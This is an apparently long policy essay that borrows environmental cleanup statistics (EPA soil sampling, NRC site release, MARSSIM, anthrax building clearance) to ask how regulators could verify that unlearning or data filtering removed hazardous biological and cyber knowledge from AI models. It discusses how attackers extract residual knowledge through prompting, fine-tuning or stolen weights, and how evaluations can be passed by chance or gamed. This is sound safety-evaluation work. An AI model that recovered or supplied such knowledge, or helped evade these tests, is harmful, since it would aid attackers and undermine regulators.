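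Cleanup agencies have sometimes drawn the opposite conclusion from the presence of other sources. EPA's January 2024 guidance on lead in soil set a screening level of 200 parts per million, but 100 where people were also exposed to lead from elsewhere, because EPA was considering their total dose. In October 2025 EPA dropped the lower level, citing clarity and consistency. The National Safe and Healthy Housing Coalition (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the single level is not backed by rigorous analysis.

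An attacker can combine a model with public papers and other models, so several models that each add little may add a lot together. Marginal risk doesn't capture this, because it measures each release separately. A regulator could partly address this by fixing the baseline at a certain date, or by excluding from it any model that would have failed the standard, so that bad releases don't automatically raise the baseline.

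A risk-based standard sets its limit according to the expected harm, as the soil calculation and most Superfund standards do. For a model, the corresponding measurement is how much it helps an attacker. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers with a chosen level of skill and give them a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. The difference between the two groups' success rates estimates how much the model helps.

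Companies already use a loose criterion based on potential harm. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A criterion based on harm is better than one based on a test score, but this one has no numerical threshold for "meaningfully".

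To get a number, a regulator would need something like the soil equation. Suppose that N people a year make a serious attempt with the model's help, and that the model raises each one's chance of success by Δp. If the regulator will tolerate at most t additional successful attacks a year, the limit is

Δp ≤ t / N

With invented values of one additional attack per thousand years (t = 0.001) and ten attempts a year (N = 10), Δp can be at most 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. With one attempt a year, the limit would be one in a thousand, and with a hundred, one in a hundred thousand. Nobody knows N to within a factor of ten, and a helpful model might raise it by encouraging people who would not otherwise have tried. A trial with a few hundred volunteers also could not detect a difference of one in ten thousand. The equation is useful mainly because it shows how much we have to assume to make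 a risk-based claim about a model.

### What "near chance" leaves out

Developers and researchers commonly report that unlearning has brought a model's WMDP score near chance, which is 25 percent on four-option questions. That threshold doesn't define an acceptable level of remaining capability, because it depends on the number of options. If the questions had five options, chance would be 20 percent and the model would be just as dangerous.

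The 25 percent figure isn't technology-based, because nobody derived it from what the best method can achieve without too much damage to other abilities. It isn't a background level either, since a reference model with good general knowledge of biology could score above chance without having seen anything hazardous. In that case, pushing an unlearned model down to 25 percent would also remove harmless knowledge. The figure doesn't represent parity with public sources, because a person could presumably look up many of the answers in a library. It also isn't risk-based, since nobody has shown that a model at 25 percent gives attackers no help or that one at 35 percent gives them too much.

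Requiring a score "near" chance leaves open how much knowledge may remain. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. On this simple assumption, RMU's 31.2 percent on the biology questions means that the model still knew about 8 percent of the answers, compared with about 52 percent before unlearning. Whether 8 percent is harmless depends on which answers the model still knows.

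A score near chance most resembles what environmental cleanup calls a "nondetect", a laboratory's report that it found none of a chemical. A nondetect depends on the sensitivity of the instrument as well as on what is in the soil. California limits carbon tetrachloride in drinking water to 0.5 parts per billion, while the federal limit is 5. The National Academies attribute the difference to what each agency thought laboratories could reliably measure, since the two had reached similar conclusions about the cancer risk. The National Contingency Plan treats detection limits as one factor in setting a cleanup goal, not as the goal itself. ITRC reports that regulators increasingly prefer risk-based decisions to ones based on "background" or "nondetectable" levels. However, regulators did use nondetection as the standard for buildings contaminated with anthrax, where they had no agreed safe dose.

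EPA leaves the cleanup level to risk assessors, engineers and soil scientists, and asks statisticians only to work out how to test whether a site meets it. When the standard for unlearning is that a model scores "near chance" on a test, the people who wrote the test have in effect chosen how much remaining capability is acceptable, probably without meaning to.

### Why the level depends on later use

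The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the radiation dose that people can receive from a former nuclear site once it is released for unrestricted use. Under *Radiological Criteria for License Termination* (eCFR, 1997), the owner has to show that the remaining radioactivity will give an average member of the most exposed group no more than 25 millirem (a unit of radiation dose) above background in any of the next thousand years, including any dose from well water. The owner must also have reduced the radioactivity to levels that are "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

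If further cleaning would do net harm, or if the remaining levels are already as low as reasonably achievable, the owner can apply to restrict the land instead. Legally enforceable controls must then keep the dose to the same 25 millirem a year. The owner must also calculate the dose if the controls failed, which may not exceed 100 millirem a year. That limit rises to 500 if the owner shows that reaching 100 is technically unachievable, prohibitively expensive or harmful on balance, but the site then needs durable controls and a check at least every five years. For every restricted site, money must be set aside so that an independent party can take over the controls, and the owner must seek advice from the people who may be affected.

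Restricting a site allows more material to stay in the ground, because fewer people come into contact with it, but it doesn't raise the permitted dose while the restrictions work. It also adds a second limit that applies if the restrictions stop working.

The NRC is reconsidering part of this. On July 15, 2026, it published a proposal that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation protection standards since 1991. The proposal keeps the 25, 100 and 500 millirem figures but removes ALARA, which the agency considers too subjective. Owners releasing a site would instead show that further reductions are not justified, given the harms they could cause, such as traffic accidents. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026). The same article raises the worry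 that doses could gradually rise toward the limits. The NRC expected to finalize the rule within months.

A regulator of AI models would face the same choice between a ceiling alone and a ceiling with a duty to go lower where that is easy. A ceiling alone is simpler to enforce, but it gives developers no reason to go below it. The duty invites arguments about how much further reduction is reasonable, but it seems more valuable for models than for radiation, because a ceiling on hazardous knowledge is much more likely to be set at the wrong level.

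Under the Superfund rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), EPA expects to treat the worst material, such as liquids and highly toxic waste, wherever practicable, and to contain waste that poses a relatively low long-term threat. Restrictions on deeds and water use supplement these measures, but EPA may not rely on restrictions alone unless active measures are impracticable.

Drinking water limits often apply to polluted groundwater even if nobody drinks it or is likely to, as long as people could. Regulators differ on which water counts as drinkable. EPA excludes water with more than 10,000 parts per million of dissolved solids and California excludes it above 3,000, while Florida may allow ten times the drinking water limit in groundwater of poor quality or low yield. All of these tests depend on what the water is fit for, not on the owner's plans for it. Applying the same approach to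 an AI model would mean assessing what a user could do with it, including by fine-tuning it, whatever purpose the developer released it for.

Regulators close some contaminated sites that haven't met their cleanup goals. According to the National Academies, California closed many petroleum tank sites where the groundwater still failed its cleanup objectives, because officials judged the threat to the public to be low. Other states have similarly closed low-risk sites where the remaining chemicals, such as benzene, are known to biodegrade.

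A small model with little general ability might deserve similar treatment, since a few hazardous facts are not much use if the model can't reason about them. However, a downloaded model retains whatever hazardous knowledge it contains. Some of that knowledge becomes outdated, as when software makers patch a flaw the model could help exploit, but knowledge of pathogens stays useful for much longer. Restoring what a developer removed is also likely to get easier, so a model that looks like a low threat at release may become a greater one.

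### Open weights and monitored services

A model that a company serves from its own computers resembles a restricted site, with filters and monitoring as its controls. Evaluators could assess it with a pair of limits like NRC's. They would measure how much the model helps an attacker with the safeguards working, and again without them, to represent failed safeguards or stolen weights. The first result would have to meet the ordinary limit, and the second a higher one, because failure is less likely than normal operation. NRC's ratios of four and twenty come from radiation policy, and there is no reason to copy them.

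Only the second measurement applies to an open-weight model. The bare model has to meet the ordinary limit by itself, even after any fine-tuning an attacker could afford. License terms that forbid misuse are like a deed restriction with no way for officials to check compliance. They may deter a company worried about legal liability, but they shouldn't count as a remedy when the concern is someone planning mass murder.

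The same unlearned model can therefore be acceptable behind a monitored service, which has other safeguards, but not as a download, where unlearning is the only safeguard.

Restricting access is safer for a hosted model than for contaminated land in one way and riskier in another. The NRC requires money in trust because contaminated ground remains after its owner goes bankrupt, whereas the company or a court can switch off a hosted model and delete it. But unlike land, a model can be stolen, and one theft of the weights can turn a monitored service into an open release, so the second limit deserves as much attention as the first.

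Cost may also favor monitoring. In studies for private parties, the EPA discounts future costs at 7 percent a year, so a dollar spent in 50 years counts as about 3 cents today. The National Academies note that this favors remedies whose costs come late, such as pumping and treating groundwater for decades. Discounting would also make monitoring look cheap to a developer comparing it with a new training run on filtered data, even if the developer had to keep monitoring for as long as anyone used the model.

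### The missing dose-response curve

The soil calculation depends on the slope factor, and the National Contingency Plan expects the risk range to be based on "the relationship between dose and response". Hazardous knowledge has no dose-response curve, because there is no unit for a dose of it, the response is a rare and deliberate act, and a determined person will look elsewhere for whatever the model can't provide. According to this objection, calling a level of remaining capability acceptable implies a scientific basis like toxicology's when the data for one don't exist.

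Even with more data, no single curve could convert average scores into harm, because pieces of knowledge work together. If a person with the model's help gets each step of a ten-step project right 90 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If unlearning cuts one step to 10 percent and leaves the others alone, the average over the steps falls only to 82 percent, but the chance of success falls to about 4 percent. Lowering every step to 82 percent would give the same average but about a 14 percent chance of success. In the first case, an attacker who could look up the missing step in a library would bring the chance back to at least 35 percent.

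Defenders of a set level can answer that the curves used in cleanup are less certain than they look. Regulators have relied on the linear no-threshold model for low doses of radiation. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes this model as the assumption that harm is directly proportional to exposure, with no safe threshold. A 2025 presidential order directed NRC to reconsider it. In its proposal, NRC criticizes the model as leading to overly cautious measures at low doses, although AIP reports that the draft would continue to use it. Agencies have regulated for decades with a curve whose lower end is still in dispute. This reply has some force, but radiation scientists can at least extrapolate from cancers observed at higher doses. No comparable record exists for biological weapons built with an AI model's help, and no regulator would want to wait for one. Cyberattacks may be different.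 Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI use in real attacks, from which researchers could eventually learn how much help makes a difference.

A better reply is that some standards don't need a curve relating dose to harm. Technology-based and background-based limits don't, and even within toxicology, neither does the National Contingency Plan's standard for poisons other than carcinogens. It defines an acceptable level as one to which people, including sensitive groups, can be exposed for a lifetime without harm, with "an adequate margin of safety". Regulators can set that level without knowing how fast harm rises above it.

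A regulator could treat models in this way. Evaluators would look for conditions under which trials detect no help to an attacker, and then require a margin, such as testing with volunteers who are more skilled than the attackers the regulator expects, or with more fine-tuning than those attackers would use. The size of the margin would be a judgment, as it is for chemicals, where differing safety factors are part of why Massachusetts and California disagree about perchlorate. But a trial may find no effect because it was small or its volunteers made little effort, so the method only works if the regulator specifies how large an effect the trial must be able to detect.

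Without a curve, a cautious regulator can also set too strict a standard. If a developer must show that a model gives no meaningful help, and no test can show that, the standard amounts to a ban on capable models. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

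For open weights, the most defensible limit at present is probably one based on the help people can already get from public sources, with a margin. After an attack with a stated budget, the model should give people of a stated skill level no detectably greater help than those sources do, measured against a baseline fixed in advance. This standard can't be converted into a probability of harm, such as one in a million, and a regulator who adopts it should say openly that the threshold is a policy choice.

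## Who must prove what, and how many samples it takes

A regulator who has set an acceptable level still has to judge each site or model from a limited number of measurements, and some results will be unclear. Counting an unclear result as a pass leaves the risk with the people exposed to the hazard, while counting it as a fail makes the owner pay for more testing or cleanup.

### Contaminated until the data show otherwise

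EPA's soil guidance treats an unclear result as a fail. Its null hypothesis, the statement that stands until there is strong evidence against it, is that the site does not meet its cleanup standard. If the owner takes too few samples, or the samples vary too much, to provide that evidence, the site still counts as contaminated.

EPA describes how the burden of proof shifts at a working waste facility with monitoring wells. At first, the operator has the benefit of the doubt, and anyone who suspects a leak has to prove it by showing that contaminant levels in the groundwater exceed both the background level and a limit such as a health standard. Once tests establish this, the operator must clean up and then prove that the water is clean.

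The same measurements can therefore lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the limit is 50 and the average estimated from a set of samples is 48, give or take 5. Before the flip, the operator can carry on because nobody has proved a violation, but afterward the operator has to keep cleaning because nobody has proved compliance.

Small differences in wording can undo the presumption. EPA advises that a cleanup order require work to continue until sampling shows, with reasonable confidence, that concentrations are below the standard. An order that only forbids concentrations above the standard can let an owner stop at 48, even though it sounds just as strict.

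The burden of proof has already shifted to the developer of an unlearned model. A developer who reports removing hazardous knowledge concedes that the model once had it, and so should have to show that any remaining hazardous knowledge is acceptable.

Pretraining filtering is a harder case, because nobody has shown that the filtered model had the knowledge. But if a similar model trained on unfiltered data has the knowledge, the developer is relying on the filter to keep it out, and should have to show that the filter worked. A model that has shown no sign of hazardous knowledge, and whose developer doesn't claim to have removed any, could keep the benefit of the doubt until a test finds some.

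### When a regulator may presume that a site is clean

Radiation surveys follow the same rule, with an exception. The main American guide to them is the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which EPA wrote with NRC and the Departments of Defense and Energy. It covers buildings and surface soil. EPA's *Download the MARSSIM Manual and Resources* dates the current revision to July 2026 and the previous one to August 2000. The manual is not binding, and NRC points out that "should" in it marks a recommendation.

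The usual presumption, which MARSSIM calls Scenario A, is that the area exceeds its limit. Earlier EPA guidance had compared a statistical test to a trial, where the court presumes the accused innocent and would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. The agencies behind MARSSIM consider that approach risky for the environment and would rather fail an area that complies than release one that doesn't.

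Their worked example shows how strict Scenario A is. A company that made small radioactive sources left traces of cobalt-60 in its building. Ten readings in one part of the manufacturing area averaged 2,185 counts per minute, and ten in a similar, uncontaminated building next door averaged 287. The difference of 1,898 is just under the limit of 1,900. But individual readings in the contaminated area varied with a standard deviation of 182, so the true difference could plausibly be as high as 2,000. Under Scenario A, the surveyors can't release the area based on these readings, though they could have if they had started by presuming that it met the limit.

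The exception, Scenario B, presumes that the area is clean. MARSSIM describes it as appropriate when the limit is zero, or no radioactivity beyond the natural background. An owner can't prove that contamination is below zero, however many samples the surveyors take, so every site would fail under Scenario A. Under Scenario B, the planners choose a level above zero that the survey must be able to detect, and the site passes unless the survey finds significant contamination.

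A survey with too few samples hurts the owner under Scenario A, because a clean site will probably fail, but helps the owner under Scenario B, because the survey is likely to miss real contamination. MARSSIM therefore requires a calculation after every Scenario B survey to check that it could have detected contamination at the chosen level, and advises regulators to monitor the design and fieldwork closely. The EPA Science Advisory Board (2025), which reviewed a draft of the revision, supported including Scenario B.

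A regulator that required a model to contain no hazardous knowledge at all would have to use something like Scenario B, because no finite test can prove complete absence. It would have to choose the smallest amount of knowledge worth finding, then check that the developer's test could have found it. The same applies to a claim that an unlearned model is indistinguishable from a reference model. If the regulator accepts some remaining hazardous knowledge, it can use Scenario A, which gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly.

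### Two errors and the power curve

The opposite of false clearance is demanding more work on a site that already meets its standard, which we can call false failure. Statisticians call the two errors Type I and Type II, but which is which depends on whether the site is presumed to meet the standard, so the plain names are less confusing.

The chance of either error depends on how contaminated the site really is. A power curve plots the probability that a site passes against its true level of contamination. In EPA's example, with a limit of 1.0 part per million, a site exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing. A site at 0.6 has an 80 percent chance of passing, and so a 20 percent chance of false failure. With a perfect test, the curve would drop straight from 100 percent to zero at the limit. Taking more samples or reducing the variation between them brings the real curve closer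 to this shape. With a fixed number of samples and the same test, a regulator can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

MARSSIM deals with this by defining a "gray region" just below the limit, where planners accept that many compliant areas will fail. For the cobalt-60 building, this region ran from half the limit to the limit. The planners calculated that with nine readings per area, an area at half the limit would have a 95 percent chance of passing. An area just under the limit would almost always fail, as this one did. An owner who wants to pass without taking hundreds of samples has to clean well below the limit.

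The 5 percent rate for false clearance is a convention. MARSSIM advises planners to consider how quickly harm rises above the limit. On the linear model used for radiation, a site 10 percent over the limit carries only 10 percent more risk, so the agencies can tolerate a fairly high error rate right at the limit, as long as the survey reliably catches sites far above it. Where harm begins abruptly at a threshold, they advise a low error rate. Hazardous knowledge may be closer to the threshold case, since one recovered step can make a whole project feasible. This is an argument for a false clearance rate of 1 percent or less.

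Wrongly failing a model also does harm, because the developer may have to repeat the unlearning, damage more of the model's useful abilities, or train a new model. The developer can reduce this risk by testing the model on more questions, which is usually much cheaper than repeating the unlearning or training a new model.

### How many clean samples are enough

The simplest way to test a site is to take n samples at random and pass the site only if none exceeds the limit. Let p be the smallest share of contaminated soil that the regulator considers unacceptable. If a share p of the soil is above the limit, one random sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of false clearance at or below α, the regulator needs

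(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 99 percent confidence that 99 percent of the site is clean, α and p are both 0.01, so n is 4.605 / 0.01005, which rounds up to 459. For 90 percent confidence that 90 percent is clean, n is 22. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p at 95 percent confidence, so ruling out a problem in one sample in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean samples.

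Even a very clean site may produce an occasional high reading, so EPA also gives the numbers for rules that allow a few:

| Chance of false clearance | Share of site to show clean | No high readings allowed | One allowed | Three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 459 | 662 | 1,001 |
| 5 percent | 99 percent | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 22 | 38 | 65 |

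Allowing three high readings doesn't raise the chance of false clearance, because the test also takes more samples. It does make clean sites less likely to fail. If only 0.1 percent of a site's soil exceeds the limit, a tenth of the allowed share, the site would still fail the 459-sample test about 37 percent of the time, because one high reading is enough to fail it. With 1,001 samples and three high readings allowed, it would fail about 2 percent of the time.

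The sample size also depends on how close the site is to the limit. In an example from EPA, a site passes if less than 20 percent of its area has more than 1.5 parts per million of mercury. The manager accepts a 5 percent chance of false clearance and wants an 80 percent chance of passing if the site is truly clean. If P₀ is the permitted share and P₁ is the true share, the usual approximation is

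n = [(1.645 √(P₀(1 − P₀)) + 0.842 √(P₁(1 − P₁))) / (P₀ − P₁)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. If the true share is 10 percent, the manager needs 83 samples. If it is 15 percent, the number is 368, which EPA says may be impractical at many sites. At 18 percent it would be about 2,400. The gap between the true share and the permitted share is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the work.

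The same arithmetic works for a model if a sample is a prompt and a high reading is a hazardous answer. If 459 prompts chosen at random from a large pool all produce harmless answers, a regulator can be 99 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the prompts in the pool would produce hazardous ones. This assumes that the grader recognizes every hazardous answer. If the grader misses a fifth of them, the regulator needs 574 prompts.

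EPA recommends treating every high reading as real unless someone can show that it was a mistake. Likewise, an evaluator who gets one hazardous answer should not dismiss it as a fluke. EPA also warns that if heavy contamination interferes with the laboratory's equipment, the lost samples will tend to be the most contaminated ones. Similarly, if an unlearned model produces gibberish on hazardous questions, evaluators who discard the unreadable answers lose the ones they most need to understand.

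### A test score with a margin of error

Developers more often report a score on a multiple-choice test. Suppose an unlearned model gets 27 percent on four-option questions and the regulator's limit is 30 percent. The questions are a sample of all the similar questions that someone could have written, so the score has a margin of error. If s is the score and n is the number of questions, an approximate one-sided 95 percent upper bound is

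s + 1.645 √(s(1 − s) / n)

If a model scores 27 percent on a 400-question test, the upper bound on its true score is 27 + 3.65, or about 30.7 percent. If it gets the same score on 1,273 questions, the size of WMDP's biology set, the bound is 27 + 2.05, or about 29.1 percent. If the developer has to prove that the true score is below 30 percent, the model passes the longer test and fails the shorter one.

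A power curve for this rule shows the effect of the longer test more fully. The percentages are approximate:

| True score | Chance of passing with 400 questions | Chance of passing with 1,273 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent (guessing) | 74 percent | 99 percent |
| 27 percent | 39 percent | 77 percent |
| 30 percent (the limit) | 6 percent | 5 percent |
| 33 percent | less than 1 percent | less than 0.1 percent |

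A model that knows nothing fails the shorter test about a quarter of the time. The developer can almost eliminate this risk by using more questions, and doing so hardly changes the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the limit.

A developer may instead report that a model's score is "not significantly above chance". This approach treats the model as having no hazardous knowledge unless there is evidence that it does. On a 50-question test where chance is 25 percent, a model can get 17 right, or 34 percent, without scoring significantly above chance. The upper bound on its true score is then about 45 percent. A model whose true score is 40 percent would pass such a test almost one time in four.

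This rule also gives the developer a reason to ask fewer questions. A model that scores 27 percent passes on a test of 400 questions, where that score is not significantly above chance, but fails on a more careful test of 2,000, where it is. A regulator who has to accept the claim can use the safeguard from MARSSIM's Scenario B and require proof that the test could have detected a stated amount of knowledge.

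A developer can also pass by luck if it tests repeatedly. If a model is exactly at the limit and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of false clearance, five attempts with fresh questions give it a 23 percent chance of passing at least once. Developers usually produce many versions of a model during unlearning, so the regulator needs to know how many they tested as well as the result for the one they submitted.

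EPA describes a sequential test that allows repeated looks at the data without this problem. The planners calculate two boundaries in advance, then compare the running count of high readings with both after each sample. The site fails if the count rises above the upper boundary and passes if it falls below the lower one. Otherwise sampling continues. On average this takes 30 to 60 percent fewer samples than a test of fixed size. A site close to the limit may need more than the fixed number, and EPA suggests stopping at twice that number. For soil, the method is practical only when a laboratory can return results quickly. It should suit AI evaluations well because a model can return answers in seconds.

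All these calculations treat the questions as independent, which they may not be. If a benchmark has ten questions about each of many topics, a model that can answer one question can probably answer some of the others on the same topic. The effective number of questions is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of questions per topic and r is the correlation between answers on the same topic. With ten questions per topic and a correlation of 0.2, 1,273 questions are equivalent to about 455 independent ones. This raises the upper bound on a score of 27 percent to 30.4 percent, so a model with that score no longer passes.

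### Averages that hide the dangerous part

Even a precise average can mislead. EPA gives the example of an open field with a waste pile on a quarter of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pile has 150 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of soil, the rest of the field has 10, and the limit is 50. The average for the whole site is 45, so the site passes with the waste pile still there. EPA's solution is to define the pile and the rest of the field as separate sample areas before sampling, and to decide on each separately.

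Averaging over a benchmark can hide dangerous knowledge in the same way. Suppose 64 of the 1,273 biology questions concern one family of viruses, and the model still answers 80 percent of these correctly but guesses on the rest of the benchmark. Its overall score is 27.8 percent, with an upper bound of 29.8 percent, so it would pass a 30 percent limit while knowing most of the answers about those viruses. Maiwald and colleagues found this in protein models, whose ability fell on average but barely fell for the influenza family.

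EPA recommends using the average for chemicals whose effects build up over years, because people moving around a site are exposed to roughly the average concentration. Where a single exposure can cause harm, EPA recommends checking that nearly all of the site is below the limit. Misuse of a model is more like harm from a single exposure.

Testing each subject separately takes many more questions. With a limit of 30 percent and a 5 percent chance of false clearance, a test needs about 860 questions for a model that is guessing to have a 95 percent chance of passing, so ten subjects would need about 8,600. Requiring the model to pass in every subject, as a site has to pass for every chemical, doesn't raise the chance of false clearance, but it does raise the chance of false failure. A model that guesses throughout would pass all ten tests only about 60 percent of the time, so the developer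 would want even more questions.

Stratified sampling is a cheaper but weaker alternative. Planners divide an area into fairly uniform parts, called strata, sample each one, and combine the results into a single decision. They take more samples where a stratum is large or variable and fewer where sampling is expensive. In EPA's example, a site with heavy metals has high ground, where planners expect 5 percent of the soil to be contaminated, and low ground, where they expect 10 percent. The low ground is more variable but costs twice as much to sample. These differences nearly cancel, so the two get about the same number of samples.

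This makes the overall estimate more precise and guarantees that the planners look everywhere. An evaluator could similarly divide prompts by language and style of question, so that the test isn't almost entirely in plain English. But the final decision still rests on an average, and good results in other strata can mask a bad result in one, so the most dangerous subjects need separate decisions.

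### Looking hardest where the contamination was

MARSSIM sorts areas into classes to direct effort. Class 1 areas have, or had before cleanup, contamination that may exceed the limit. Class 2 areas may contain some radioactive material but probably not above the limit, and Class 3 areas should have little or none. In the cobalt-60 building, the floor and lower walls of the manufacturing area were Class 1, the upper walls and ceiling were Class 2, and the offices and lawn were Class 3.

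An area that was above the limit stays in Class 1 after cleanup. The agencies explain that cleanup often leaves some material behind, and this residue tends to sit in small areas of high concentration. Moving an area to a lower class requires a high degree of confidence, based on existing data, that no single measurement would exceed the limit.

For an unlearned model, Class 1 would cover the subjects in the forget set. Class 2 could cover neighboring subjects from which the model might reconstruct the missing knowledge, and Class 3 unrelated subjects. This would concentrate expert time on the subjects that matter most and prevent a developer from using a low score after unlearning to justify testing those subjects less. The classification is less reliable for models than for buildings. Operating records can show surveyors where a company handled radioactive material, but nobody knows in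 advance which harmless subjects would help a model reconstruct what was removed.

MARSSIM also sets a higher limit for small areas. In the cobalt-60 example, the average can be at most 1,900 counts per minute above background, but a patch of about 14 square meters may reach 2,700. Surveyors move detectors across the surface to look for such patches between the fixed measurement points. If the detectors aren't sensitive enough, planners put the points closer together. For some materials, such as tritium, no spacing would be close enough, so planners have to decide the smallest patch worth finding and an acceptable risk of missing it.

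A model could also have two limits, such as 30 percent overall and 40 percent in any one subject. Automated prompts could serve as the detector, and experts could follow up on suspicious answers. Some hazardous knowledge will be like tritium, because an automated grader can't tell whether a detailed laboratory protocol would work. For that knowledge, the regulator would have to state how large a gap in testing it would accept.

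Under EPA's method for finding hot spots in soil, a clean result only rules out hot spots of a stated size and shape, with a stated probability. The planners assume a size and shape for the hot spot and lay out a regular grid of samples. In one example, they search a lagoon of 45 by 73 meters for an ellipse 5 meters long and 2 meters wide. A triangular grid with points 5.6 meters apart takes 104 samples and has a 10 percent chance of missing the hot spot. With only 40 samples, the points are 9.1 meters apart and the chance of missing it rises to 55 percent. If the hot spot is 4 meters wide instead of 2, the chance of missing it with 104 samples is at most about 1 percent.

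After a hot spot is found and removed, EPA requires a new search of the entire area, on a grid with a new random starting point, before anyone can conclude that the area has no others. By the same reasoning, when testers find a prompt that extracts hazardous knowledge and the developer trains the model not to answer it, the testers should repeat the whole search with new prompts, because retrying the old prompt can only confirm that the developer fixed that one.

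The grid itself does not transfer well to prompts. It works for soil because contamination spreads, so a nearby sample will detect it, and because a site has only two or three dimensions. Prompts can vary in far more ways, and ten features with ten settings each make 10 billion combinations. A prompt may also elicit the hazardous knowledge when no similar prompt does. Evaluators can still cover a coarse grid, such as ten subjects in eight languages with six styles of question, which has 480 combinations. This would catch a failure that affects a whole language but could easily miss one that depends on an exact phrase.

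### Attackers do not choose prompts at random

Evaluators can use a random sample to draw conclusions about the pool it came from, but prompts have no natural pool. If evaluators sample from ordinary use, most prompts will be about homework, recipes and office work, and the model will look safe even if it still has hazardous knowledge. Sampling from a list of hazardous questions is better, but the result then depends on who wrote the list.

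Suppose that the evaluators do find a suitable pool, and that an attacker draws prompts from it at random as well. If each prompt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes M attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. To show with confidence 1 − α that this probability is no more than q, evaluators need

n = M × ln(α) / ln(1 − q)

clean tests. For 95 percent confidence that the attacker has at most a 10 percent chance, n is about 28 times M. An attacker who can automate 10,000 attempts would force the evaluators to run about 284,000 tests without a single hazardous answer. This is possible with automatic grading, though probably not if experts have to read the answers.

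If one prompt in a million works, 10,000 random tests will find nothing about 99 percent of the time. A real attacker is harder to guard against, because they can learn from failed attempts which changes bring the model closer to answering, and may find a working prompt much sooner.

Evaluators can avoid part of the difficulty by sampling attackers instead of prompts. Each sample would be a team with a stated level of skill, a fixed budget and freedom to try any method. A successful extraction would count as a high reading. Under the zero-exceedance rule, if 59 teams all fail, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of similar teams would succeed. If only 22 teams are sampled and all fail, the regulator can be 90 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent would.

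These figures hold only if the teams work independently and are a random sample of the attackers the regulator is worried about. Teams recruited for a safety test meet neither condition, because they tend to read the same papers and try the same methods first. A low success rate is also less reassuring for attackers than for soil samples, because if five teams in a hundred succeed, any one of them can publish its method for the other ninety-five to use.

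## What knowledge tests measure and what they miss

A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is reassuring only if the test would have detected the knowledge had it remained. Soil laboratories can usually promise that a sample contaminated with arsenic will test positive, but the agencies that tested American post offices after the anthrax attacks of 2001 could not promise the same for anthrax. Developers who report low scores are in much the same position as those agencies.

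### Clearing buildings after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Spores spread through postal facilities and a Senate office building. Because nobody could name a safe number of spores, officials adopted a "no growth" criterion. A fumigated building could reopen only if laboratories couldn't grow anthrax from any of the samples taken there.

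Zero spores is the strictest possible limit, but a crew can find zero because it failed to pick up the spores that were there. At a mail facility in Wallingford, Connecticut, dry swabs found nothing, but investigators who returned with wet wipes and vacuums found contaminated sorting machines, with about three million spores in one sample.

In *Anthrax Detection* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the testing of 286 postal facilities, where most results were negative. The crews had chosen where to sample by judgment, which works well for finding spores quickly but gives no basis for a confidence level. The agencies also hadn't validated their methods experimentally, so nobody knew what share of the spores a swab lifts from a surface or how many the laboratory then loses. A negative result could mean that the building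 was clean or that the test had missed the spores, and GAO concluded that such results deserved little confidence.

Laboratories validate a method for measuring a contaminant by adding a known amount of it to a clean sample and checking what share the method detects. This share is called the method's recovery. The method's detection limit is the smallest amount it reliably detects.

### What WMDP contains

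WMDP is the closest thing AI evaluators have to a standard test for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues built it with specialists in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, who outlined how an attack would proceed and wrote questions about the knowledge it would need. Because a public test of the dangerous details would itself instruct attackers, the questions cover material that leads up to those details or is closely related to them. The team also removed questions that were too sensitive to publish.

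An early version of the test had more than 4,000 questions. The version in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) has 3,668. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), and their topics include bioterrorism, genetics and research on viral vectors. Another 1,987 questions concern cybersecurity, and the remaining 408 concern chemistry.

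Proxy questions work for an ordinary model because the harmless-looking material they test and the dangerous details appear in similar training texts, so a model that can answer questions about one can probably answer some about the other. Unlearning can break this link. WMDP comes with forget sets for biology and cybersecurity, and developers commonly use them for unlearning. When they do, the test measures removal in the area they targeted and may miss dangerous knowledge that remains outside it.

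Even with perfect questions, the test could not reliably detect small amounts of remaining knowledge. A model that guesses on all 1,273 biology questions will usually score within two points of 25 percent, so suppose a regulator flags any score above 27 percent. The regulator would then have a 95 percent chance of flagging a model only if its true score were at least about 29 percent. A model that knows some answers and guesses the rest would reach that score by knowing about 5 percent of them, or nearly 70 questions. For chemistry, which has fewer questions, it would need to know closer to 10 percent.

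These figures assume that a model which knows an answer will pick the right letter.

### Why a model can know the answer and choose the wrong letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to process the question, recognize the right option and output its letter. Unlearning can interfere with any of these steps. A score near 25 percent may therefore mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model can no longer connect it to a letter, or that the model hardly works at all.

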